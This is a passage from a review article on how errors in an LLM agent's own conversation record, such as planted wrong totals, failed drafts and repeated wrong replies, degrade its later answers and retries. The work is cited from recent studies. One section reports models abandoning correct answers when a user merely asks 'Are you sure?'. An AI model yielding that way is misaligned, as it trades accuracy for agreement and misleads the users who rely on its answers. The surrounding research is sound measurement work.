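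Another of their experiments gives better evidence. On four tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it received the information piece by piece, 76.6 when the user also restated everything in a final turn, and 90.9 when it received the same information as a list in a new conversation. The model had all the information in the last two cases, so the 14-point gap between them comes from having the earlier conversation in its context. That gap includes the effect of a longer context as well as any influence from its earlier attempts.

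Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, that the main problem is a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them. Misread intentions could produce bad early guesses, but that would not rule out models also sticking to those guesses once they have made them.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the role of the model's own replies. They took finished conversations of this kind, kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. Their five models included the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, which both still did worse when they received instructions in pieces than when they received them all at once.

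On tasks with a simple pass or fail, the change turned 303 of 595 failed conversations (50.9 percent) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones (14.7 percent) into failures. Over all tasks, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. In a smaller sample, Li and colleagues repeated the filler word until each reply had its original length, and the improvement was practically the same (0.068 against 0.069), so a shorter context does not explain the gain. Some of the changed outcomes may be random. When the researchers reran 60 selected interventions under identical settings, 17 did not give the same kind of result all three times.

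The average combines very different results across tasks. Blanking the replies raised the score by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software services, but lowered it by 0.133 on programming, where a model often needs its earlier code. It also lowered one model's score, that of DeepSeek V3.2, by 0.149 on average. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that old replies are needed less in everyday chats, where one-sentence summaries of them often work as well as the full text, partly because 36.4 percent of users' messages in real conversations can stand alone. An agent's steps seldom stand alone, so its record is harder to discard.

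Li and colleagues then blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the instruction had lowered the score. In 63.7 percent of them, blanking a single reply was enough to improve the result. The reply's distance from the end made almost no difference (correlation of -0.005). These conversations therefore fit badly with THERP's simplifying assumption that only the task just before affects the current one.

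The experiment shows that a model's own text can make it fail a task it would otherwise have completed, and that this still happens with recent models. It does not show that commitment alone is responsible. A blanked reply might have contained a wrong number that the model reused, or a run of errors that made new ones more likely, an effect researchers call self-conditioning.

### Giving up correct answers

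Models also abandon their answers easily, which is hard to reconcile with simple stubbornness. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, in which ten models answered classification questions and then had every answer challenged, right or wrong. The models changed 46 percent of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of about 17 percentage points. They changed 27 percent of their answers after "Are you sure?" and 57 percent after "I don't think so, are you sure?", though neither challenge contains any evidence about the question.

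Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3 percent of its wrong answers and 10.4 percent of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell because it started with far more right answers than wrong ones. About 88 of every 100 first answers were correct, so it lost roughly 9 correct answers and could gain at most 3 or 4 by changing wrong ones. The net loss of 5 or 6 points is close to the 6.4 that Laban and colleagues measured.

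Kumaran and colleagues found both tendencies in the same models. Seeing its own answer made Gemma less willing to change it, yet Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose a model is 80 percent sure of an answer, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as the rule requires. A fall that large would take this model from 80 to about 37 percent, and it would switch. Advice that agreed with Gemma had roughly the effect it should. With its own answer in view, Gemma still gave opposing advice about twice the proper weight, but the boost from seeing the answer offset much of this, and it switched in 39 percent of these trials instead of 85 percent.

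An agent that works alone may go many steps without a challenge to its answers. If these results carry over, the invoice agent will tend to keep its figure of 1,450 until the payment fails to match. A user who then asks whether it is sure may get a different figure, but the question gives the agent no reason to change invoice 2 rather than one of the nine it read correctly.

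## Testing the next step after errors are placed in the record

An agent that defends 1,450 is still dealing with invoice 2. To test whether wrong notes also make an agent more likely to misread invoice 8, an unrelated document, researchers write the notes themselves and see what the model does next.

### Rewriting the record

The method keeps the task and the turn fixed. In the invoice case, every trial would show the model the same seven invoices and then ask it to process the eighth. The experimenter would replace the agent's seven earlier entries with others in the same format, choosing how many are wrong. Repeating this with many sets of invoices gives an error rate at step 8 for each share of wrong entries. With turn-by-turn scoring, reusing an old error does not raise the rate.

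Suppose the model gets 99 percent of first invoices right, and 95 percent of eighth invoices when all its notes are correct. The four points are the cost of length. If accuracy at the eighth invoice drops to 70 percent when half of the notes are wrong, the errors account for the other 25 points. Sinha and colleagues call this further loss self-conditioning. On the scale for human operators, k is 0.05 and c is 0.30, so

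a = (0.30 - 0.05) / (1 - 0.05) = 0.26

which lies between moderate and high dependence. The match with THERP is loose, because this experiment varies the share of errors in the whole record, not a single failure just before.

An early preregistered test of GPT-3.5 for "incorrectness cascades" suggests that the difference matters. The model had to complete simple statements by choosing between two words, such as whether apples are red or blue. Its record contained between 0 and 10 earlier answers, all false. Under most of the ten instructions tested, one false answer made no measurable difference, and it took at least three to push the error rate above 10 percent. Each further false answer then added about 7 points, and after ten the model was wrong roughly 70 percent of the time. Since it made almost no mistakes with an empty record, a was near 0 after one error and about 0.7 after ten. Testing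 only the step after a first mistake would therefore have shown no dependence.

Telling GPT-3.5 that it always answers correctly did not prevent the rise in errors. Telling it to be consistent with its previous answers made the error rate much higher, at more than 90 percent after four false answers. But a record containing only false answers closely resembles an instruction to answer falsely, and an agent's real record usually contains both correct and false answers.

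### The running sum

Sinha and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, used mixed records. The prompt for their running-sum task supplies the plan and all the knowledge the model needs, which rules out several other reasons for failure. The models had to give the total without writing out any working. They were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. Accuracy declined slowly when they had to carry a total from one turn to the next, and faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

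The main experiment tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. A constant error rate therefore does not explain why more than half of Qwen3-32B's runs contained an error within 15 turns.

The researchers then rewrote the record and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone reduced it. Raising the share of wrong totals lowered it further. The scoring rule counts a repair as an error, so a model that recomputed the true total would also have been marked wrong. This is unlikely to explain the drop, because without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, with 670 billion and about a trillion parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers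 in a turn, let alone the hundred needed for a repair.

Larger models lost less accuracy as runs got longer. With a correct record, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy still fell as errors were added to the record, and if anything the effect seemed stronger in larger models. Sinha and colleagues find this plausible because larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, including bad ones. A larger model chosen for a long run may well have a lower k, but there is no reason to assume that its value of a is lower too.

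### Why reasoning models stayed accurate

With thinking switched on, however, the smaller Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the share of errors, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right answer, which may weaken its tendency to continue in the style of the text so far. Or the models may be protected from earlier errors by the software, which deletes their thinking after each turn, so they work out the next turn afresh. The researchers read the models' thinking and found it did not refer back to earlier answers.

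Training cannot be the whole explanation. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) note in *Computation, Not Memory* that Qwen3-8B can reason or answer directly with the same weights. Reinforcement learning on those weights did not protect the model when thinking was off.

Sinha and colleagues told Gemma 3 models, which are not reasoning models, to show their working. They used a program to fill the record with earlier working that contained mistakes, and accuracy still fell as the mistakes increased. However, the models could see the faulty working in this test. When the researchers deleted it, the models imitated the bare answers that remained and stopped showing their working.

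| Model | Reasons at this turn | Earlier reasoning in view | Accuracy as errors increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking off | No | None | Falls |
| Gemma 3, told to show its working | Yes | Yes, with errors | Falls |
| Qwen3, thinking on | Yes | No | Stays level |
| Qwen3, thinking on, earlier thinking restored | Yes | Yes, with errors | Not tested |

The missing test, which would leave a reasoning model's old, faulty thinking in view, would best distinguish the two explanations. If the model stayed accurate, deletion would be unnecessary and training would be the better explanation. If its accuracy fell, deletion must be at least part of the explanation. The reverse test would take a model without this training, delete its old working and make it reason again on each turn, for example by starting every reply with the opening words of a calculation.

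Mouseli and Moayedi ran a similar test, although their agent's notes were out of date rather than mistaken. The agent had to archive unlocked files while background events changed the locks, and the announcement of each event named the file but not its new state. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, 22.8 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one. When it reasoned before each command, the rate was 1.4 to 2.3 percent, whether or not its earlier reasoning stayed in view. Most of the benefit therefore came from reasoning at the current step, which isn't quite covered by either of Sinha and colleagues' explanations.

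The researchers also picked moments when the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and they then announced a change that locked it. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with that note in view, and in 10 with the notes missing. When it reasoned afresh before answering, it did so in 21. In all 21, the file had also changed state earlier, and the model seems to have confused the events, since labelling them in order halved the errors. Fresh reasoning also has to be correct to help. When the researchers planted reasoning written for a slightly different history, the agent acted on it even though its own record contradicted it.

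Deleting old thinking can hurt performance on other tasks. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls, copying four large numbers exactly from one call to the next. With its thinking kept in the record, the model got 21 of 34 completed runs right, which by p^n corresponds to about one error in 400 calls. Another 71 runs with the same provider never produced an answer. When the software removed the thinking, the success rate fell sharply. Moving the same text into the model's visible replies didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 24 calls.

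Agent developers have good reason to keep a model's earlier thinking in its context. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that doing so improved multi-turn tool use by about 3 to 5 percent for two small Qwen3 models. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model that was built to carry all its thinking forward and did worse on agent benchmarks when that thinking was removed. Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning when earlier thinking was removed, but these agents keep it. None of these comparisons varied the number of errors in the retained thinking, so they do not show how it affects later mistakes.

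### Errors the model made itself

When experimenters rewrite a model's record, they choose the mistakes, and the model might not respond to these as it would to its own. A random wrong total might be easier to ignore than the model's own slip, or so strange that it does more damage. In a small check, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) took 147 school maths problems that Qwen2.5-3B had solved correctly and added a wrong final answer to the model's own steps. The model adopted the wrong answer 69 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent when the steps came from elsewhere, a difference that could be due to chance. Who wrote the steps mattered little, though the wrong answer was planted in both cases. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found in *Pigeonholing* that wrong answers presented in a model's record as failed attempts at the same problem do harm even when they are unlike the model's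 own.

Another approach is to let the model make its own mistakes and compare the result with a corrected record. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the controller in a 36-turn exchange with a pilot. Each model was given either its own earlier replies or those of the real controller. Under the most restrictive of five prompts, performance collapsed with the models' own replies and recovered with the real ones. In one run, a model that had repeatedly answered "Roger" did so again when it should have handed the pilot over to Hayward. Given the real controller's replies, it named the right facility and frequency. Those replies also serve as examples of good answers, so the recovery overstates the harm done by the errors alone.

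The best estimate with natural errors comes from a study of unrelated problems. In *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?*, He, Tan and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen models solve four problems in one conversation, then compared the later answers with answers to the same problems when each was posed alone. When the first answer was right, the record lowered later accuracy in maths by about half a percentage point. When it was wrong, later accuracy fell from 80.1 to 60.4 percent. Taken at face value, these results give a k of 0.20, a c of 0.40 and an a of about 0.25.

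That figure is too high, because conversations with a wrong first answer contained more hard problems. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, the record lowered the three models' scores by 13 to 20 points on average over all conversations. The results for the three problem sets imply that the mix of problems would produce a loss of about 7 points even if a wrong first answer made no difference within any set. Subtracting this lowers a to about 0.18, still slightly above moderate dependence for a human operator. Some of the remainder may reflect other differences between the conversations, since the wrong answers were not assigned at random.

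Two of these models were reasoning models, and the software had deleted their earlier thinking, as in the running-sum test. The record still lowered their AIME scores by 18 and 20 points. This result doesn't directly contradict Sinha and colleagues, because the loss includes conversations that began with a right answer, and the record contained whole written solutions instead of single numbers. But it is a reason not to assume that reasoning prevents an agent's record from affecting its later answers.

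### Longer tasks

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reviewing failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something similar had happened in roughly 48 percent of the failures on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, 33 percent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 20 percent on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. In one WebShop run, the agent got stuck in a loop of rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

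These percentages cover only failed runs, and the researchers found them by looking for notes about repeated mistakes. An agent that fails the same way five times because it misunderstands the shop would count, even if its record played no part. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that whether a step in these tasks is correct is often a matter of judgment, so they relied on an artificial task for their main result.

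In the artificial task, a wrong total does not change the next word or its number, so the model can still get each later step right. In most real work, an early mistake can spoil the steps that follow, as when an agent opens the wrong file. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on data analysis over many turns and found that most failures came from how they handled earlier results, with a share of 52 percent for GPT-5.4 and up to 69 percent for other models. The largest group was turns that were correct in themselves but relied on a wrong earlier result. Measurements of self-conditioning exclude these inherited errors by design, so they capture only part of the damage a first mistake can do.

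The two kinds of damage can also occur separately, since a planted error can persist without causing new mistakes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a ledger in which it had to number up to 400 records. Left alone, it never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's record by 10. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number, adding one correctly each time, and was still 10 too high about twenty steps later.

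*HalluHard* (2026) reports something similar for invented references in long conversations, where 3 to 20 percent of the wrong references in a first reply reappear later. The paper links this to self-conditioning, but repeating an old reference is closer to reuse. In its programming conversations, the rate of invented material fell as the conversation went on.

In Şenol's *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), three models, the most recent of them Gemma 3 12B, tracked quantities such as budgets and stock levels over 100 turns of equal difficulty. When the models saw the full conversation, accuracy fell from about 60 to 10 percent within 20 turns. Accuracy was 52 to 59 points higher when they instead saw a correct summary of the current state. The summary shortens the record, removes the model's old replies and supplies the correct values at the same time, so the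 gap cannot be attributed to self-conditioning, and Şenol does not make that claim.

Error rates can also rise when the record contains no mistakes. The model in Serval's ledger had to flag any record it had seen before. On steps with no earlier error of any kind, it got 3 of 2,682 wrong in the first 200 steps and 5 of 385 wrong after that. A second machine gave almost the same result. The error counts are small, and the later steps were harder because only they included repeats from 150 or 300 records back.

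## Testing a new attempt with a failed one in view

In the running-sum experiment, a wrong total did not change what the model had to look up and add next. In a retry, however, the model must answer the same question that the failed attempt answered. When the invoice agent's total doesn't match the payment, the agent may go back to invoice 2 with 1,450 still in its notes. Developers often leave the failed attempt in view, hoping that the model will make use of what went wrong.

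Comparing retries with first attempts would be a misleading way to measure how much a visible failed attempt hurts the next one. Agents retry only the problems they have failed, which are harder on average. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini try to fix bugs in real Python projects. About 60 percent of its first attempts succeeded. When it retried the failures without seeing its earlier attempts, only 30 percent succeeded. The prompt was the same both times, so the context cannot explain the drop. A fair test has to give the model the same problem many times, with and without the failed attempt, and compare the two success rates.

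### Clean starts and wrong drafts

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on 11 reasoning models in *Contextual Drag*. They use the title phrase to mean the loss of accuracy, and the pull toward similar errors, when a failed attempt at the same problem is in the context. The eight tasks were four sets of competition maths problems, two sets of multiple-choice questions, a test of reasoning about code and a number puzzle. Three proprietary models took only the maths tests because running them on everything would have cost too much.

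For each task, the researchers took wrong drafts from the three open-weight models that did best from a clean start, and removed the thinking from those drafts. They kept only problems that these three models got right at least twice and wrong at least twice, which excludes trivial and hopeless ones. Every model then tried each problem 16 times from a clean start, 16 times with one wrong draft in view and 16 times with two. When the researchers included a draft, they told the model to check it step by step, give a verdict and then write a correct solution, reusing any sound ideas.

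These are some of the results for AIME 2024, a US competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

| Model | Clean start | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

Only 10 of the 30 AIME problems met the selection rule, so each figure is based on 160 attempts, and GPT-5's drop with one draft is a difference of one attempt. Gemini 3 Pro got nearly everything right, which left little room to measure a loss. The drops were slightly larger in the other contests. Averaged over all four, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5 from about 86 to 83 percent and Gemini 3 Pro from about 96 to 94 percent. The strongest models tested therefore lost far less than most open-weight models, which typically lost 10 to 20 points in maths and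 often more on the other tasks.

A wrong draft in the context lowered the solve rate even when the model had several attempts. Qwen3-32B solved 98.8 percent of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in five attempts when it started without a draft, and 67.5 percent when it had one wrong draft in its context.

A second wrong draft made little consistent difference in maths but greatly reduced accuracy on other tasks. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Redux, Qwen3-32B fell from 70.6 percent to 40.5 percent with one wrong draft and 22.0 percent with two. In a few cases accuracy rose, as when a small Llama model went from 5.1 percent on one maths contest to 7.4 percent with one wrong draft and 9.8 percent with two. The drafts came from much stronger models, so even a failed one may have contained steps that the small model could not have found alone.

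On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B received only other models' drafts, while Qwen3-32B also received some of its own. The test therefore measures the effect of a plausible wrong draft, regardless of which model wrote it. Kumaran and colleagues had found that Gemma stuck with a visible answer only when the record presented it as Gemma's own. Cheng and colleagues' prompt does not identify the draft's author, so contextual drag does not seem to require commitment to an earlier answer.

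The comparison changes two things at once, because the prompt with a draft also tells the model to check it. Cheng and colleagues repeated the one-draft test without that instruction. Over the four maths contests, GPT-OSS-20B averaged about 51 percent with no draft, 18 percent when told to check the draft and 40 percent when simply shown it. About two thirds of its loss in maths therefore depended on the instruction. The researchers suggest that checking can hurt because it makes the response longer. But Qwen3-32B did better when told to check on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 34.2 percent with the instruction and 22.7 percent without it. The study lacks a useful control in which the model checks an irrelevant text before solving the problem.

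### What carries over from the draft

A model that fails after reading a wrong draft may not have taken anything from it. Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to test whether new attempts resemble the old one. In this game, the player must make 24 from four whole numbers, using each once, by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing.

Any solution can be drawn as a tree whose leaves are numbers and whose other nodes are operations. The distance between two trees is the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other, where each change adds, removes or relabels a node. Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the wrong draft is 4 × (1 + 2 × 3), which equals 28. Changing the second multiplication sign to a plus gives 4 × (1 + 2 + 3), which equals 24 and is one change away. Another correct answer, (1 + 3) × (2 + 4), has a tree of a different shape and is several changes away.

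The researchers measured how far each wrong draft was from attempts made with it in view and from attempts at the same puzzle made from a clean start. The clean attempts show how much resemblance arises when the draft is not in view, since every model produces some of the same combinations. Across the models tested, attempts made with the draft in view were closer to it than the clean attempts were. This held when the researchers removed the permission to reuse sound ideas, so that permission alone doesn't explain the resemblance.

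As the example shows, the nearest tree may be the right answer, so a small distance is not itself an error. But accuracy on the puzzle also fell, from 78.5 to 43.4 percent for Qwen3-32B. Together, the results suggest that a new attempt often keeps part of the draft's structure even when it changes the answer. The invoice agent might similarly correct a digit of 1,450 but keep reading the wrong line of the invoice.

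### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

In one version of the prompt, Cheng and colleagues told the model repeatedly, in capitals, that the draft's final answer was incorrect and must not be copied. This warning should have solved the problem if failing to notice the mistakes had been its only cause.

Labelling the draft raised Qwen3-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 41.3 to 48.8 percent, still well below the 65.0 percent it scored from a clean start. GPT-OSS-20B stayed at 17.5 percent. GPT-OSS-120B scored 66.3 percent from a clean start, 43.8 percent with the unlabelled draft, and only 25.0 percent with the label. On the Game of 24, new attempts remained closer to the draft than attempts from a clean start did.

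MMLU-Redux was the exception. Five of the six models tested scored higher on it when shown a wrong draft labelled as wrong than when starting fresh. The researchers note that this test depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the questions are multiple choice, so learning that one option is wrong leaves fewer to choose from. An AIME question has a thousand possible answers, so ruling one out helps much less.

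Cheng and colleagues also looked at the runs in which the model had correctly judged the unlabelled draft to be wrong. In these runs, Nemotron-32B, an open reasoning model from Nvidia, scored 93.3 percent on AIME 2024, above its clean score of 83.8 percent. GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5 percent, far below its clean score of 51.9 percent.

This selection favours good results, since a model is more likely to judge a draft correctly on problems it handles well. Nemotron's gain may therefore come partly from the choice of runs, as the researchers acknowledge. The bias makes GPT-OSS-20B's poor result more telling, because these were runs where it had correctly judged the draft wrong. Spotting an error and answering without being influenced by it appear to be separate abilities, and models differ in how well they combine them.

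Small agents show a similar pattern with single commands. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that when a tool call failed and the software added the call and its error message to the context, the probability of repeating that call rose from 0.06 to 0.54 among a fixed set of candidates. Telling the model not to repeat the call made no difference. The call's wording accounted for 83 percent of the effect, and marking it as failed mattered little.

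Removing the failed attempt from the context does not always help either. Gumaan compared ways of handling failure and found that deleting the failed call and trying again led to the most repetition, because it returned the model to the exact context that had produced the failure.

### Repeated refinement

Some systems repeatedly show the model its latest answer and ask for a better one. These drafts are the model's own, and some are right. When Cheng and colleagues ran this procedure 16 times with GPT-OSS-20B, average accuracy gradually declined from round to round, while taking the most common answer among independent attempts steadily improved accuracy. The gap between the two methods overstates the harm done by the drafts, because pooling answers is itself an advantage. The decline from the model's own starting point is better evidence of that harm.

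Accuracy falls when the model spoils more right answers than it repairs wrong ones. Suppose it starts with 52 right answers out of 100 and repairs 17.5 percent of the wrong ones, which was the success rate after a wrong draft in the one-draft test on AIME 2024. It then repairs about 8 of the 48 wrong answers, so accuracy falls in the next round if it spoils more than 8 of the 52 right ones, or about 16 percent. Correct drafts generally raised accuracy in the study, but a model with a low repair rate has to preserve nearly all its right answers to keep accuracy from falling.

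*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) describes the same weakness in code models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models did better when they wrote a new program without seeing the failed one than when they tried to repair it. When they could see the failed program, their next program was closer to it in wording. This effect was about equally strong at all sizes, but it harmed the larger models less because their first programs were better starting points.

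### The same wrong answer over several turns

Nam and colleagues tested a conversation in which the user keeps asking the same question and never says that the answer is wrong. The researchers wrote the model's earlier replies themselves, and every reply gave the same wrong answer without any working. For maths and programming, they used the model's most common mistake if it had made any. They call the resulting loss of accuracy and narrower range of answers "pigeonholing".

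They report that accuracy fell by an average of 38 percent in maths and 40 percent in coding for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are shares of the original accuracy, not percentage points, and they include tests in which the user suggested the wrong answer. When the wrong answer was in the model's own earlier replies, accuracy fell by 37 percent in maths and 36 percent in coding.

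The maths average covers very different results. The test used 43 problems about shapes, with two wrong replies in the record.

| Model | No earlier replies | Two wrong replies | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 6% |

Claude, the newest of the three, was hardly affected. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, and the researchers limited Gemini's thinking to 2,048 tokens, so the average is weak evidence of how a model with a full thinking budget would do.

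For the coding test, Nam and colleagues picked 50 problems that each model had failed on its first try, then put five wrong replies in the record. Each model had a different set of problems, so the models' scores can't be compared. Using failed problems also makes a large relative drop easier to get. If a model solves 20 percent of them without the wrong replies, a loss of 7 points is more than a third of its accuracy. The test is realistic for retries, which only happen after a failure, but the 40 percent figure doesn't apply to programming problems in general.

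The researchers measured how the harm grows by varying the number of wrong replies from one to five, using three small open models (2 to 4 billion parameters) and six multiple-choice tests. One wrong reply removed between 10 and 41 percent of the models' original accuracy, and four more removed a further 15 to 21 percent. Each additional wrong reply therefore did less damage on average than the first. The paper mentions similar trends for the proprietary models, but its figure for the further loss, 14 percent or more, covers only the small ones.

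When the models answered wrongly, they often gave the planted answer. On a four-option test, wrong answers unrelated to the record would match the planted one about a third of the time. Across seven open models, the share of wrong answers that matched it ranged from 45 to 87 percent after two wrong replies, and from 75 to 99 percent after ten.

Correct answers had a similar effect. When the record contained five copies of a correct but unusual program, the number of different programs Claude wrote in 50 attempts fell from 13 to 1 on one problem and from 27 to 1 on another. This suggests that the models tend toward whatever answer is already in the record, which is harmful when that answer is wrong.

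### Why reasoning does not prevent it

Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with thinking on were equally accurate on the running sum no matter how many earlier totals were wrong. On AIME 2024, however, a single wrong draft lowered the scores of Qwen3 models with thinking on by more than 20 points. In both experiments the record contained earlier answers without the thinking behind them, so deleting the old thinking cannot explain the difference.

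The tasks differ in how the old error relates to the new answer. In the running sum, the model can reason afresh from good information whatever the earlier totals were. A wrong draft gives the model an approach to the current problem, so it has to reason about the draft, either rejecting it or working out which parts are sound. This distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since He and colleagues found some loss in performance even when the earlier wrong solution was to an unrelated problem.

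Models may also reason less when they can already see an answer. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models used far fewer thinking tokens when shown earlier solutions, averaging under 2,000 with up to eight solutions in view. They then changed the old solutions little or repeated them word for word. On one programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program on its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts, although each time the software had reported a wrong answer on the same test case.

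### Retries by newer agents

Researchers do not appear to have repeated Cheng and colleagues' comparison on the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence, from coding agents, is more encouraging.

Ye and colleagues restored the original files after each of gpt-5.4-mini's 181 failures and had it try again under five conditions. Of the 181 retries, 54 succeeded from a clean start and 71 succeeded when the model could see a shortened transcript of its failed attempt. It also succeeded more often than from a clean start when it saw a lesson it had written about the failure, a digest of the test results, or both. None of these gains was statistically significant, but the 95 percent confidence intervals all fell between a loss of 2.3 points and a gain of 19.1, so a loss of 10 to 20 points, such as Cheng and colleagues found, is very unlikely here.

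The transcript contained information that a wrong maths draft lacks, including the output of the failed tests. In a follow-up on 156 of the failures, the fix rate was 12.2 points higher with the transcript than with only a notice that the last attempt had failed. However, retries given the earlier test results broke other parts of the program more often, which cancels some of the apparent gain.

How far the failed attempt had got also seems to matter. *PAUSE* (2026) took 223 failed runs of a coding agent and gave the agent new plans written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Resuming each run from just before its first change to the source code rescued 79 runs, and restarting from the beginning with the same plans rescued 81. The agent's investigation before it changed the code evidently did little harm, though the new plans may have counteracted some of the harm.

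Seeing a failed attempt can help when an agent has many tries and a reliable way to recognise success. *ReAPO* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on AIME 2025 problems, comparing independent attempts with pairs in which the model tried again after a checker had rejected its first attempt. With only a few attempts, the independent ones did slightly better. With a large budget, the pairs matched the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts using about 40% fewer responses. A problem counts as solved if any attempt is right, so more varied attempts can raise the success rate even when the average retry is no better.

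Clearing the context does not by itself give a clean start to an agent that changes files. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents 20 requests in a row on the same project, each in a new conversation. They tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Requests that started from code with an undetected mistake failed about twice as often as those that started from working code. Their failure rate was also 9 to 19 percentage points higher than that of the same requests on the human developers' version of the project, although the agent could not see the conversation in which it had made the mistake.

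## Measuring whether the agent catches its own errors

The coding agents that Cuadron and Gupta tested did worse when they started from code with an undetected mistake. Mistakes do much less harm when the agent catches them in time, so the risk of a long run depends on how often it does. Recovery has three parts. When its total comes to 90 less than the payment, the invoice agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the misread amount, and change 1,450 to 1,540 without altering the nine amounts it read correctly.

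An agent can detect an error but fail to locate it. Suppose the total in its ledger differs from the payment by 90. A gap divisible by 9 often comes from swapped digits, and a gap of 90 suggests a hundreds digit and a tens digit that differ by one. But several invoices may contain such a pair. If the agent swaps the digits on the wrong invoice, the total will match the payment and the ledger will contain two errors.

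### Fixed answers minus broken answers

Researchers usually measure recovery by having a model answer a set of questions, telling it to review each answer, and grading both versions. The net gain from review is the number of wrong answers the model fixed minus the number of right answers it made wrong.

Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. When it reviews all 100, it flags 12 of the 20 wrong answers, finds the actual mistake in 9 of them and corrects 6. It also flags 8 of the right answers and changes 5 of those to wrong ones. It ends with 81 right answers, a net gain of one. If it had changed 7 right answers to wrong ones, it would have ended with 79.

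In general, let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that review fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. Then

net gain = (1 - p)r - pb

In the example, r is 0.30 and b is 0.0625, so review raises accuracy by 0.06 - 0.05 = 0.01. Review leaves accuracy unchanged when b = r(1 - p)/p. With r at 0.30, an agent that starts at 80 percent accuracy reaches that point when it breaks 7.5 percent of its right answers, but one that starts at 95 percent reaches it at only 1.6 percent.

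Multiplying separately measured rates of noticing, locating and repairing errors may not give r, because models don't always work in that order. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a Claude model detected only 10.1 percent of its errors but corrected 29.1 percent. A model told to correct an answer may solve the problem again and get it right without noticing the mistake. When the prompt included the model's own guess about where the error was, the share it corrected fell to 12.8 percent. The most accurate model tested, from DeepSeek, got 94 percent of first answers right but corrected only 16.7 percent of the rest. It may not be worse at correcting, since the few problems it missed were probably the hardest.

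### Why the early gains disappeared

In 2023 several papers reported that models improved their answers by criticising and rewriting them. Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, was one of the best-known methods. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated some of these experiments and found that the comparisons had given self-review an unfair advantage.

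In two of the earlier papers, the software checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the review once the model was right. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of review with and without this check, on school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

| Model and test | First answer | After review, with answer key | After two reviews, without it |
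|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
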